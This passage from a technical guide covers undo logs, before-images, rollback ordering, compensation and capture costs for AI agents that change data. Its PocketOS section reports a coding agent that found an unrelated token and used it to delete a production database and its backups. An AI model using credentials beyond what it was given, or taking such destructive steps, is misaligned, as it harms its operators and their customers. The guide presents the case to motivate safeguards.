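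Step 2 of the procedure can fail because the storage is full or because the agent has permission to write a record but not to read it. OpenDev continues if it can't write its undo records to disk, while Planarian rejects a change it can't prepare to undo.

Letting an action run even when its undo record can't be saved keeps a fault in the log from stopping all work, and most actions never need to be undone. However, failures to save the record tend to come in runs. If the storage fills up a tenth of the way through a job that rewrites 10,000 records, a best-effort log misses the other 9,000, and perhaps nobody notices until they try to undo the job.

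When before-image storage fails, a call that can be reversed from its arguments alone can still go ahead once the log records the intended action. An overwrite or deletion should wait until storage works again or a person approves running it without a before-image. If a person approves it, the log entry should record that there is no before-image, so that a later undo stops and reports that it is missing.

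A "no such file" error is a valid before-image because it shows that the file didn't exist before the action. A timeout isn't, because the file may exist. If the log records both as "nothing there", undoing an overwrite after a timed-out read will delete the file instead of restoring its contents.

If no before-image could reverse a call, the software can postpone it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds emails and similar actions until the rest of the task has succeeded, and discards them if it fails. In the paper's test, the software sent all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. The method relies on a developer having labelled each tool correctly. The agent also receives only a notice that the email is queued, so postponement doesn't suit a call whose real result the agent needs for its next step.

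### The PocketOS deletion

A before-image has to survive the action it is meant to reverse. In April 2026, a single call deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, along with the backups its staff could reach. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how the company lost its production data. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version of the system, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It searched for another, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. The request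 consisted of the command volumeDelete and the volume's id, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway's version of events, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main points. It reproduces the same request and confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account.

Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so the agent deleted them without sending a separate command. Crane wrote the next day that the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. The company restored it and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, while customers were arriving to collect cars. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) puts the outage at more than 30 hours.

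The missing data was later recovered, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored it 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. But Crane had alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later still had no answer on whether recovery was possible. Leib dates the recovery to Sunday and Farrant to Monday, two or three days after the deletion.

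Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion had also made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper specifies which copies the team used, but PocketOS couldn't restore either set itself.

### Where before-images must live

An undo log on that volume would have been lost with the database, even if the software had followed the five steps carefully. The undo_log table that shares a transaction with the customer data has the same weakness. It is still worth keeping because it captures the right old value, but another program should copy its rows to separate storage as soon as possible. The copy must be complete before any call that can delete a table, a database or a volume.

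Keeping the log on a second volume in the same account would have protected it from that call, but the token could have been used to delete the second volume too. Before-images therefore need storage that the action can't affect and the agent's credentials can't access, preferably in a different account or with a different provider.

The program that saves undo records needs its own credential, which can add records but can't change or delete them. The program should run on another machine, such as a proxy between the agent and the service. Hiding the credential on the agent's own machine is unreliable. The PocketOS agent found a token nobody had meant it to use, and Joshi reports that Crewroom breaks its own rule that stored logins be hidden from every tool. For the same reason, blocking a call after a failed capture works only if the agent has no other token it can use to make that call.

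### How long to keep an undo record

How long a record is useful depends on how long mistakes take to surface. Somebody may notice a wrong phone number the next day, but an error in monthly billing could go unnoticed for five weeks. Discarding records when the agent's task ends is too early, since people often review the work later. Storage costs limit how long records can be kept.

The log should keep entries with an unknown outcome until somebody resolves them, preferably before the idempotency key expires. If the undo relies on inverse commands, the log should delete its oldest entries first, because reversing Monday's change to a customer's credit may also require the record of Tuesday's change.

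Older backups are spaced further apart, which limits how well they can replace missing undo records. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If PocketOS used all three schedules and noticed a mistake after ten days, every remaining daily backup would contain it. The latest clean backup would be a weekly or monthly one, up to a week older than the mistake, and restoring it would lose the good changes made since that backup.

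Many undo records also depend on a service's recovery window. After a soft delete at Railway, the log entry may contain only the instruction "undelete this volume", which stops working after 48 hours even if the log keeps entries for 90 days. The entry should include that deadline, and the software should alert a person well before it passes. If the data must stay recoverable for longer, it is safest to copy it before the deletion, because a deleted volume may be unreadable until somebody restores it. If the window closes and no other copy exists, the software should mark the entry irreversible.

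A service's backups can also become useless before they expire. Railway can restore a backup only into the project and environment it came from, so backups are little help if an agent has deleted the whole project and the 48-hour window for recovering that project has passed.

Sometimes the company has to delete an undo record early. If customer 412 asks it to erase all their personal data, the undo log still contains their old phone number and the saved contract. To find and delete these, the company needs a log it can search by customer and a credential that the agent doesn't have.

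## Restoring the earlier state without erasing later work

Suppose a manager discovers on Tuesday morning that an agent gave customer 412 a wrong phone number on Monday. The undo log still holds the old number, 555-0142, but it can't show what other people have done to the record since. A colleague may have corrected the number overnight. The undo therefore has to start from the current data and reverse only the agent's changes that nobody has since overwritten.

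### The undo procedure

1. Stop the agent from changing the data any further, and select the log entries to reverse. Leave out calls that changed nothing, and settle any entry whose outcome is still unknown.
2. Check that every saved copy is readable, that no recovery window has closed, and that whoever runs the undo has permission to write the data back.
3. Sort the entries from newest to oldest.
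4. Read the current data for the first entry and compare it with the after-image. If they differ, somebody has changed the data since, and the software needs a policy for that case.
5. Log the reversal before making it, with a reference to the original entry and a copy of the current data.
6. Write the old data back, on the condition that nothing has changed since step 4.
7. Log the reply, mark the original entry as reversed, and go on to the next one.

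Step 2 covers all the entries before the first write because discovering a missing copy later could leave the data only partly restored. The after-image in step 4 takes little work or space to record. For a phone number, it is usually already in the call's arguments, and for a large file, a short fingerprint of the new contents is enough for the comparison.

The copy in step 5 is a before-image for the undo. A database doesn't need one for its compensation log records, but a manager may want to reverse an undo after learning that the agent's number was right.

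An undo can also stop halfway. Microsoft's *compensating transaction*, a guide for cloud developers, recommends recording progress so that the software can resume where it failed, and making each step idempotent because a retry may run it twice. A subtraction therefore needs its own idempotency key. The software should create this key and log it in step 5. If it reused the original addition's key, the service could treat the subtraction as a repeat and do nothing.

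*Cordon* is stricter about interrupted work. Its recovery rules call for manual review if a crash leaves receipts for only some of a transaction's commands, because the software can't tell how far execution got. Manual review also seems right for an interrupted undo with steps that are neither idempotent nor protected by a key.

### Why the newest change goes first

Suppose the agent changed customer 412's number twice. Call 3 replaced 555-0142 with 555-0199, and call 6 replaced 555-0199 with 555-0177. Each log entry holds the number that its call overwrote.

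| Order of reversal | First write | Second write | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 555-0199 (from call 6) | 555-0142 (from call 3) | Correct |
| Oldest first | 555-0142 (from call 3) | 555-0199 (from call 6) | The agent's first wrong number |

Checking the after-image doesn't fix the problem of undoing calls in the wrong order. If the software started with call 3, it would find 555-0177 instead of the recorded 555-0199 and wrongly attribute the later change to another writer, when the agent had made it.

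Skipping the intermediate step and writing the oldest before-image, 555-0142, straight back works if nobody else wrote to the field between the agent's calls. But suppose a colleague entered 555-0123 after call 3, and call 6 overwrote it. Writing back 555-0142 would then lose the colleague's correction. If the software instead undoes the calls in reverse order with the check, it restores 555-0123 and then compares it with call 3's after-image, 555-0199. These don't match, so it stops and leaves the colleague's number in place.

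The sequence of undo steps also matters across records if one depends on another. An agent that created a customer and then an order for that customer has to delete the order first. Unrelated changes are less constrained. Enterprise Integration Patterns requires reverse sequence for successive operations on the same resource, while Microsoft's guide allows other sequences, and even parallel steps, where the work permits.

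Undoing an old change while keeping a newer one can cause a later undo to restore the rejected value. If the manager rejects call 3 but keeps call 6, the phone number needs no change, because call 6 has already replaced the wrong number. But call 6's before-image is 555-0199, so undoing call 6 later would bring the rejected number back. The software should mark call 3 as rejected, so that undoing call 6 restores call 3's before-image, 555-0142, instead.

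### When somebody has changed the data since

| Policy | What the software does | Where it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional restoration | Writes the before-image back, whatever is there now | Data that nobody else can write to | It erases later work without warning |
| Restoration if unchanged | Writes back only if the data still equals the after-image | Single fields and small records | A harmless later edit can block the undo |
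| Three-way merge | Reverses the agent's edit and keeps edits made elsewhere | Text files; records with several fields | The merged parts may contradict each other |
| Logical inverse | Runs the opposite operation on the current value | Balances, counters and sets | The result is wrong if somebody has overwritten the value |
| Referral to a person | Shows the old, changed and current versions | Overlapping changes | It takes time, and the person may not know which version is right |

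For a single field such as a phone number, restoration if unchanged is the sensible default. In SQL it takes one statement:

```
UPDATE customers SET phone = '555-0142'
WHERE id = 412 AND phone = '555-0199';
```

If the number is still the one the agent wrote, the database changes one row. If a colleague has since entered 555-0123, no row meets both conditions, so the database changes zero rows and the colleague's correction stays. Because the database checks and replaces the number in the same statement, another writer can't change it between the two steps.

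The undo can also match zero rows for other reasons, so the software should read the record before it reports a conflict. If the number is already 555-0142, an earlier attempt at the undo probably succeeded. If the record is gone, somebody has deleted it. Undoing a call that cleared the number requires the condition "phone IS NULL", because "phone = NULL" is never true in SQL.

The condition should cover only the fields the agent changed. If it compared the whole record, a new postal address would block the undo of a phone number. But comparing values can miss a person's decision. Suppose a colleague rang 555-0199, reached the customer and saved the same number again as confirmed. The value still equals the after-image, so the undo would replace a number that somebody has just checked. A version number would show that save, but it also changes after unrelated edits. It seems best to base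 the decision on the value, and to have a person look at the record if the version has changed and the field is important.

For additions, the logical inverse (subtracting the same amount) is better than either form of restoration, but using it requires evidence that the later changes were also additions or subtractions. An outside service may not provide that evidence.

A three-way merge compares the after-image with the before-image to find the agent's edit, and with the current version to find everyone else's later work. If the two sets of changes affect separate places, the software can reverse the agent's edit and keep the later work. The merge needs the full after-image, not just a fingerprint of it.

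A merge without conflicts can still produce a document that contradicts itself. Suppose the agent changed the payment term in a contract from 30 days to 60, and a colleague then wrote in another paragraph that late fees start "after the 60-day term". The merge restores 30 days in the first paragraph but leaves 60 in the second. Someone should therefore read the merged version of a contract.

### Tests on files, a database and a code repository

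Waghmare and Sufi tried three of these policies on private text files. They used four versions of a file, with plain or accented and other non-English characters and with two kinds of line ending. Four scenarios and three policies gave 48 observations:

| Scenario | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
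| Later edit to another paragraph | Later work erased | Undo deferred, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Later edit to the same line | Later work erased | Undo deferred, later work kept | Undo deferred, later work kept |
| No before-image available | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld |

All four versions of the file gave the same result in every cell. Whole-file restoration erased the later work in all eight cases that had any, and the merge completed the undo only when the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the last row, the software never let the agent edit the file, so those 12 observations test only the refusal.

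These results are expected, since a whole-file copy overwrites whatever is there. The four versions differ only in characters and line endings, so they test the merge software more than they represent real documents. Comparing the guard with the merge is more useful. The guard protects the colleague's work but leaves the agent's mistake in place, so a deferred undo has to reach someone who will finish it.

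The tests also covered the SQLite tool write_query, with two sets of data for each case. The tool had already committed the change when it returned, so a ROLLBACK command afterwards found no open transaction and could not undo the change. Conditional updates built from saved values restored the row when nobody else had written, or when someone had since edited a different row. When someone had edited the same row, the update matched zero rows and left the later value in place.

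In another test, the agent's tool created a table and someone else added a row to it. Dropping the table restored the database's earlier state exactly, but it also deleted that row. In a comparison with the starting state, this would have counted as a perfect undo.

Git keeps a project's history as a chain of commits, and the documented undo for git_commit moves the branch back by one commit. When a contributor had committed after the agent, this command removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file was still on disk. The command selects a commit by its position in the chain, which changes when someone adds a later commit. The undo record should therefore hold the agent's commit id, and the software should check that this commit is still the latest before moving the branch back. This kind of check deferred the undo in both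 test cases.

Nobody in these tests saved anything between the check and the restoration, so the tests don't show how the policies behave in a race. The conditional SQL update prevents the race by checking and writing in a single operation. A file guard that reads the file, compares it and then writes will overwrite anything a colleague saves between the read and the write. Cloud storage may accept a conditional upload with a version tag, but local files rarely offer an equivalent. For those, the software should lock the file if other programs respect the lock, or otherwise run the undo when nobody is editing.

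### Undoing a transaction that others have built on

A bulk change can collide with later work in a few rows and be perfectly reversible in the rest. Oracle's database has a feature for this, Flashback Transaction, which uses stored undo data to build and run compensating transactions, according to Oracle, while the database stays online. Suppose an agent changed 200 phone numbers in one transaction and colleagues have since edited three of the same rows. Oracle's *DBMS_FLASHBACK* lists four options:

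- NOCASCADE, the default, stops with an error and reports the first dependent transaction.
- NOCASCADE_FORCE runs the undo without regard to the colleagues' edits.
- NONCONFLICT_ONLY restores the 197 rows that nobody else has touched.
- CASCADE reverses the colleagues' transactions too, in reverse order of commit.

For the phone numbers, the best choice is to restore the 197 rows and pass the other three to a person. Such a partial restore would be a bad choice for a transfer between two accounts, because reversing only one side creates or destroys money. Cascading makes sense when the later transactions only processed the agent's bad data, but not when they contain corrections.

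The procedure leaves its changes uncommitted, holds locks that prevent new dependencies, and writes a report. The administrator then commits the changes or rolls them back. An agent's undo across outside services can't be held uncommitted for review in this way, but the software can at least compare every current value with its after-image and list the conflicts before it writes anything.

Oracle describes dependencies as arising when two transactions write the same row, or from primary and unique keys. A colleague who only read one of the wrong phone numbers and then dialled it would not create a dependency under this definition.

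### Sagas and compensation

Where restoration is impossible, the remaining option is compensation. Its best-known form is the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987 for long-running database work. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, describe a saga as a set of fairly independent transactions, each of which may commit before the whole saga does. If the saga later aborts, compensating transactions cancel the effects of those that have committed. With transactions *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, and a compensating transaction *C*ᵢ for each *T*ᵢ, a saga that fails after its third transaction typically runs

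*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁

When an agent books a trip, each booking takes effect immediately, and the agent cancels the earlier ones if a later one fails.

A saga gives up isolation, so transactions from other sagas can run between its steps and read a booking that the agent is about to cancel. Compensation can also cost money. A cancelled flight may bring only a partial refund, as Microsoft's guide notes, and the airline may charge a cancellation fee.

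Compensation can also go wrong in ways that restoring a local file can't. arc42's *saga pattern*, a reference page for software architects, lists several failures. A compensating action may fail. The coordinating software then retries it and calls an operator if the failure is permanent. A payment that seemed to time out may go through after its refund. An email sent too early can't be withdrawn when a later step fails.

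If the agent sends its confirmation email only after every booking has succeeded, a failed booking won't lead to a false confirmation. But a language model chooses the order of its calls as it goes, so a developer can't rely on the agent to leave the email until last.

### How Atomix holds back what it can't undo

Atomix, the system that Mohammadi and colleagues built, enforces that order in software. A developer writes a small adapter for each tool, which declares what data the tool touches and what kind of effect it has:

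| Kind of effect | Example | When the agent makes the call | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, possibly at a cost | File edit, refundable booking | Runs at once | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Bufferable | Change to data in memory | Waits | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Email, money transfer | Waits | Atomix discards it |

In the Atomix paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The reservations run immediately and return real booking references, but Atomix holds the email. If a reservation fails, Atomix cancels the others in reverse order of dependency and discards the email.

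Atomix groups such calls into a transaction and closes the group once every call has returned. It must then decide whether the group may settle, meaning that the held calls run and the others become final. Success of the group's own calls isn't enough, because an earlier transaction by another agent might still change the same booking. Every transaction therefore has a number, *e*(*T*), that gives its place in the order. Each resource *r*, such as one booking, has a counter called its frontier. The software that coordinates the agents may raise the frontier to *e* only after every transaction on *r* with a number below *e* has finished. Transaction *T* may settle when

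frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or changed.

Suppose one agent is changing the address on an order in transaction 7, while another has read the order and is trying to cancel it in transaction 8. The cancellation can't settle until transaction 7 finishes. If transaction 7 changed the order after the second agent read it, Atomix aborts transaction 8 and retries it with the new data.

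Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with their own versions of other methods. One test used customer-service tasks in a simulated shop and made 30% of the tool calls fail. In another, tasks that were due to abort tried to send 500 emails. A third, synthetic test combined faults, four competing agents and messages that couldn't be recalled.

| Method | Shop tasks completed cleanly | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 | Clean runs in the combined test |
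|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 | 65% |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 53% | 200 | 25% |
| Saga-style compensation | 7% | 400 | 24% |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 3% | 0 | 63% |
| No transactions | 0% | 500 | 17% |

(In Try-Confirm-Cancel, each service first makes a provisional reservation and later confirms or cancels it.)

The email column is the strongest evidence. Saga-style compensation let out 80% of the invalid emails because it acts only after a failure, when the email has already gone. Replay sent some while repeating calls. On shop tasks, Atomix led replay by only 17 tasks to 16 out of 30, and a longer comparison with 114 runs at a 10% fault rate also ended in a statistical tie. In the combined test, three other methods, including Try-Confirm-Cancel, were statistically level with Atomix. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that each of them has a different drawback, such as waiting time,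 rejected work or more code per tool. A 30% fault rate is also far above what a working service would produce, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use.

Mistakes in the adapters remove this protection. When the researchers deliberately labelled the email tool as an ordinary reversible one, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. In a separate test with adapters that declared only some of the data they touched, 66 of 200 runs violated the rules set for the data. Transactions with two irreversible calls are also vulnerable, because Atomix has to release the calls one after the other. If the second keeps failing, Atomix can only report that the first has already gone out.

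Atomix doesn't replace an undo log. Once a transaction settles, Atomix treats its effects as final, so a manager who finds a wrong phone number the next morning still needs a record of the old one. Atomix compensates for a file edit by restoring the previous contents, which requires a before-image. Like CoAgent and Planarian, it misses changes that bypass its software, so its compensations need the same check for later writes as any other undo.

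### What no before-image reverses

Some effects cannot be undone even when every saved copy is perfect and nobody else has written to the data. The most obvious example is a message that somebody has read. Waghmare and Sufi class an intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored message, because readers may remember it or have copied it.

An agent can leak data without sending a message. If it opens contracts/412.pdf to anyone who has the link, restoring the old access list prevents further downloads but doesn't remove copies people have already made. The service's access log, if there is one, may show whether anyone downloaded the file, and so whether the company has to tell the customer. If a password or access key leaks, the company should cancel it and issue a new one, because restoring the earlier state would leave strangers with a credential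 that still works.

Decisions that others have based on the changed data are harder to spot. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that works out possible meeting times from a stale calendar, picks one and sends invitations. Software can roll back the first step and compute the times again, but the invitations may now name a time that isn't on the corrected list. The DART system does not roll back a step by itself if a later, committed step has used its output. People declare in advance what each kind of step reads and produces, and which effects the software may roll back.

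In an audit of 47 recovery attempts, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12. Yang and colleagues judged none of the 35 unsafe and none of the 12 blocks unnecessary. With the check for later users switched off, DART allowed rollbacks that invalidated finished schedules and repairs. The researchers injected all the failures at points where DART could observe them, and they had reviewed the declared dependencies beforehand. The audit is therefore good evidence that the check works when the declarations are right, but it didn't test undeclared dependencies. When DART blocks a rollback, it reruns the whole task instead. In a scheduling task, the rerun produces a valid meeting time, but the people who received the first invitation still need a cancellation.

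Most people who act on an agent's changes are outside its task, and nobody has declared which data they read. Suppose an agent wrongly added 30 to customer 412's credit of 120. A salesperson saw 150, accepted an order for 140 and shipped it. The credit is now 10, and subtracting the agent's 30 leaves the customer 20 short. The undo log can show when the credit was wrong and by how much, and the order history shows what the customer bought in that time, but someone still has to decide whether to bill the customer for the 20 or write it off.

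## What capturing prior state costs

An undo log takes time and storage on every write, even though most writes will never be reversed. The total depends on how much data the writes replace, how often the agent writes, and whether the software can save the old data while the model is doing something else.

### Storage

Suppose a run makes *n* writes, and write *i* replaces data of size *s*ᵢ. The before-images for that run take up

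*B* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ

If the operator makes *r* such runs a day and keeps the before-images for *d* days, the log levels off at

*S* = *r* · *d* · *B*

Neither formula includes the size of the new data. Creating a 1 GB file adds only a note that the file didn't exist, whereas deleting one adds 1 GB.

Take an invented run of 1,000 writes, with a command log that uses 300 bytes per call:

| Writes | Prior size of each | Before-images | Command log |
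|---|---|---|---|
| 900 record updates | 2 KB | 1.8 MB | 0.27 MB |
| 95 file edits | 200 KB | 19 MB | 0.03 MB |
| 5 file deletions | 1 GB | 5 GB | Under 0.01 MB |
| All 1,000 | | 5.02 GB | 0.3 MB |

With one run a day and 30 days' retention, the before-images take up about 151 GB and the command log 9 MB. Deletions account for 150 GB of the before-images. Halving the size of every saved record and file edit would save only 0.3 GB, so calculating the total for each kind of write first shows which ones are worth shrinking. At an assumed price of $0.02 per GB per month, storing the before-images costs about $3 a month, so storage cost is a poor reason to omit them.

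Pre-images of small updates can also take up a lot of storage if there are enough of them. In *Capture pre-images for ONLY specified change events*, a feature request for the database MongoDB, Royal describes a customer with 20 million documents of 4 KB each, or 80 GB in total. The customer's software updates each document about 30 times after loading it. MongoDB would save a pre-image for every update, taking up 2.4 TB, 30 times the size of the data. The customer needed pre-images only for deletions.

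Shorter retention reduces the total in direct proportion. MongoDB's expireAfterSeconds setting controls how long pre-images are kept. By default, they last until the matching events drop out of the database's operation log. That log normally has a maximum size, so a busy week could shorten the time available for an undo. Longer retention leaves old phone numbers, contracts and other personal data in one more place that somebody has to protect.

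### Extra reads and latency

Suppose each extra read takes 40 ms. If the software waits for every one, 1,000 reads add 40 seconds to the run. If the model spends three seconds deciding on each write, the run takes at least 50 minutes without the reads, and they lengthen it by about 1.3%.

Some reads can overlap with the model's work. If an agent is going through a list of customers, the software can fetch customer 413's record while the model is deciding what to do about customer 412. The model takes three seconds to decide and the read takes only 40 ms, so overlapping them would remove nearly all of the 40 seconds from the running time. However, reading early leaves more time for the record to change before the write, so the write has to be conditional to be safe. The software also has to know which record comes next, and often it can't know until the model finishes writing its tool call.

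The 40 ms is enough to capture a small record but not a large file. Copying 1 GB at 100 MB per second takes ten seconds, so copying the files before the five deletions adds 50 seconds, more than all 1,000 reads combined.

Forcing each copy onto the disk adds to the delay. MySQL's manual warns that forcing the database's own log onto the disk before every commit can slow the server down.

### Quotas, fees and waiting

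A service's request limit can matter more than latency. If a service accepts 100 requests a minute, a fast script needs at least ten minutes for the 1,000 writes, and at least 20 if it reads before each one. An agent that thinks for three seconds per write makes only about 20 writes a minute, so the extra reads wouldn't push it over the limit. A write that returns the old value needs no second request. Reading 100 records at a time also saves requests, but lengthens the gap between read and write.

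Capturing prior state can raise a bill indirectly by triggering an automatic move to a larger server. In the forum thread *Tier increase via Autoscaling after implementing FullDocumentBeforeChange*, a MongoDB customer asks about such moves after turning on pre-images. A reply explains that MongoDB writes pre-images to a separate collection, and that the extra load may trigger a move if the server is already near capacity.

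Other writers may have to wait while the software saves the old data. If a lock covers a 40 ms write, at most 25 writes a second are possible. If it also covers a 40 ms read, the limit falls to 12. This hardly matters when the lock covers only one customer's phone number, but Planarian's proxy has a single lock for all its requests, so agents that share a proxy would queue. Holding a lock while waiting for the model's output is much worse. Lyu and colleagues rule it out for agents because the lock could last for minutes.

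### Work for each tool

Someone also has to write and maintain the capture code, such as CoAgent's prepare steps or Planarian's rewriting rules. *Cordon*'s prototype has about 14,400 lines of handwritten code, and moving it to another agent framework still requires a wrapper and a description of what each tool reads, writes and affects.

If a developer needs one day to write and test the capture code for each tool, 20 tools take four working weeks, which costs far more than $3 a month for storage. A crude method, such as OpenDev's snapshots of the whole project, saves more than necessary but works for every tool, so it may be cheaper than a precise one. A precise method makes more sense for a few tools that agents use constantly or that handle very large amounts of data.

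### Planarian's measurements

Guo and colleagues measured the overhead of capture on 50 database tasks, in which an agent changed a PostgreSQL database through MCP. They recorded the agent's requests once, then replayed them with and without Planarian, so the model's choices were the same both ways. Planarian took a snapshot after every request and also rolled back the database and the agent's local files, so the result includes some of the overhead of undo.

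The extra statements that save old rows and affected keys made MCP round trips 30% longer, but lengthened the whole task by less than 0.3%. MCP requests therefore made up no more than about 1% of the total time. Planarian as a whole added 3% to the task time, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the extra statements, the rollbacks, and snapshots that delayed the agent when it sent several requests in a row.

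Yang and colleagues report similarly small figures for DART. Its recovery bookkeeping took 19 ms in a navigation task that lasted 9.3 seconds, and 46 ms in a scheduling task that lasted 29.9 seconds. The saved data never exceeded about 15 KB. Total running times rose by 1.2 and 2.9 seconds, more than the bookkeeping can explain. They attribute this to variation between live runs, but with only five runs of each task, it is hard to rule out another cause.

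### Why the model's latency hides the cost, and when it doesn't

The added SQL belongs in the same transaction as the agent's write, so it can't run while the model is generating its next action. The delay is small only relative to the model's time, since a database request takes milliseconds and a model's decision takes seconds. Planarian's snapshots of local files and programs take longer, but they can run in the background after one tool call while the model generates the next. The agent has to wait only if the model finishes before the snapshot does.

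The model's thinking time no longer hides the reads when the agent makes many writes without consulting the model in between. If the model writes a script that updates 1,000 records in a loop, and each read and each write takes 40 ms, the loop takes 80 seconds instead of 40. At the extreme, a database that runs short transactions with no model involved can lose a good part of its throughput to logging, as VoltDB's comparison with ARIES showed.

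Copying more state than necessary can slow an agent considerably. Guo and colleagues compared Planarian, which saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, with a version that copied all of the agent's running programs and its file changes every time. On 16 software build and configuration tasks, the full copies added 59% to the running time, while Planarian added less than 3%. On nine system administration tasks, the full copies added 20% and Planarian added 1%. These tests covered the agent's own machine, not before-images from an outside service, but a tool that saves an entire table to protect one row would have the same problem.

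In another test, an agent explored several solutions to each task and took a snapshot at each step. Full copies took ten times as long as Planarian's snapshots, yet the search was only 9% slower with full copies because every step also included two calls to the model. Guo and colleagues expect the difference to grow if models become faster or snapshots more frequent. A slowdown percentage measured with a slow model may therefore be too low for a faster one.

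*Cordon* copies the agent's working folder before running a command, so start-up time grows with the folder's size, regardless of how much the command changes. To limit the delay, it leaves out large folders, such as those holding downloaded program libraries.

### Full and partial before-images in MySQL

In the MySQL database, a setting that saves space can make undo impossible. MySQL's binary log records changes so that other servers can copy them, and administrators also use it to recover data. In the row-based format, the log stores a before-image and an after-image of each updated row, only a before-image of each deleted row, and only an after-image of each inserted row. The setting, binlog_row_image, controls which columns these images contain. It has no effect in the statement-based format, which records the SQL command instead of row images.

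Here is what the log would contain after an agent changed customer 412's phone number:

| Setting | Before-image | After-image | Can the log reverse the update? | Could it reverse a deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full (the default) | The whole old row, with 555-0142 | The whole new row, with 555-0199 | Yes | Yes |
| noblob | The old row without long text and binary columns | The new row without unchanged long columns | Yes | Except for the long columns |
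| minimal | The customer's id, 412 | 555-0199 | No | No |
| Statement-based format | None | None; the log holds the command | No | No |

(The table assumes that the customer's id is the primary key, the column that identifies each row.)

The minimal setting still records a before-image, but only to help another server find the right row. The id is enough for that, so MySQL leaves out the number that the agent overwrote. After a deletion, the log contains the deleted customer's id and nothing else about them.

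MySQL's comparison of log formats recommends the minimal setting to reduce the size of row-based logs and how long the server locks them. This is sensible advice for copying data between servers, but Percona's *MySQL binlog_row_image set to MINIMAL* warns that the setting omits data needed to recover from corruption or human mistakes. The same data is needed to recover from an agent's mistakes. If a row takes up 2 KB, changing 10,000 phone numbers adds about 40 MB to the log with full images and probably less than 1 MB with minimal ones, but the minimal images omit the old phone numbers.

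A partial before-image can be enough to undo an update if it contains the row's id and the old value of each changed column, in this case 412 and 555-0142. None of the three settings produces this. To undo a deletion, the before-image has to include the whole row.

MySQL can shrink the log and still allow changes to be undone. It can compress the log, which takes processor time but loses no data. When an update changes a small part of a large JSON document, MySQL can also record only that part in the after-image. With the full setting, the before-image still holds the whole document.

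### Ways to capture less

| Method | Effect on the invented run | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Save only changed fields | Saved records shrink from 1.8 MB to perhaps 0.05 MB | Fields that the call changed unexpectedly |
| Copy-on-write | The deletions need no copying time, but their 5 GB stay occupied | A copy on separate storage |
| Deduplication | Identical files take up space only once | Processing time, and safety if the only copy is damaged |
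| Move to trash instead of copying | The log shrinks to about 21 MB | Recovery once the trash is empty |
| Service-side versioning | The log holds version ids instead of old data | Control over how long old versions last |
| Capture only where the undo needs it | Additions and creations need no extra read | Protection against a wrong classification |

*EvoUndo* (2026), which studies agents that modify the software around their own model, compares three kinds of undo record. Full snapshots averaged 1,165 bytes, and records of only the affected fields' old values averaged 178. The paper's own method, which stores a small recovery program and the data it needs, averaged 394, so a program that reverses a change isn't always smaller than a before-image. Restoring a full snapshot also erased later changes in all 300 tests.

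**Copy-on-write** storage leaves old data in place and writes new data elsewhere, so a snapshot only has to keep a reference to the old data. Planarian uses a copy-on-write file system, and in a test with 8 GB of data, its incremental file-system snapshots were 231 times as fast as full copies. A snapshot saves less space if the agent deletes whole files, because it keeps all their contents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes an agent file system that also records changes in a journal, which takes longer to replay as it grows. The old data normally shares a disk or an account with the current data, so an important file still needs a copy elsewhere.

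Deduplication works well when an agent takes many snapshots of files that rarely change. OpenDev gets it from git, which identifies each file by a fingerprint of its contents and stores identical contents once. Bui explains that a scheduled clean-up prunes old data after seven days. A team that reviews an agent's work monthly would need a longer period. Deduplication saves no space when an agent deletes five files with different contents, and it makes one customer's data harder to erase because several log entries may refer to the same copy.

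Moving the five files to the trash avoids the 50 seconds of copying and the 5 GB in the log. The files still take up their original storage until somebody empties the trash, which the agent must not have permission to do. Thirty retained runs would then add only 0.6 GB of before-images.

If the database can keep versions, one command can replace many captures. *Git4Data* (2026) describes a database in which a user can take a named snapshot of a table before an agent starts, then ask for the rows that differ from a later snapshot. Those rows also include changes that colleagues made in the meantime, so the agent's log is still needed to tell which changes were the agent's.

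Another common way to reduce the amount of saved data is to leave out whole folders. *AgentRewind* doesn't save empty directories or most file permissions, and it skips the history of a git repository at the top of the agent's working folder. Rewinding in such a repository restores the files but leaves the agent's commits in place. This affected only 2 of the 82 tasks in the paper's tests, but it would affect nearly every task for a coding agent that always starts at the top of a repository.

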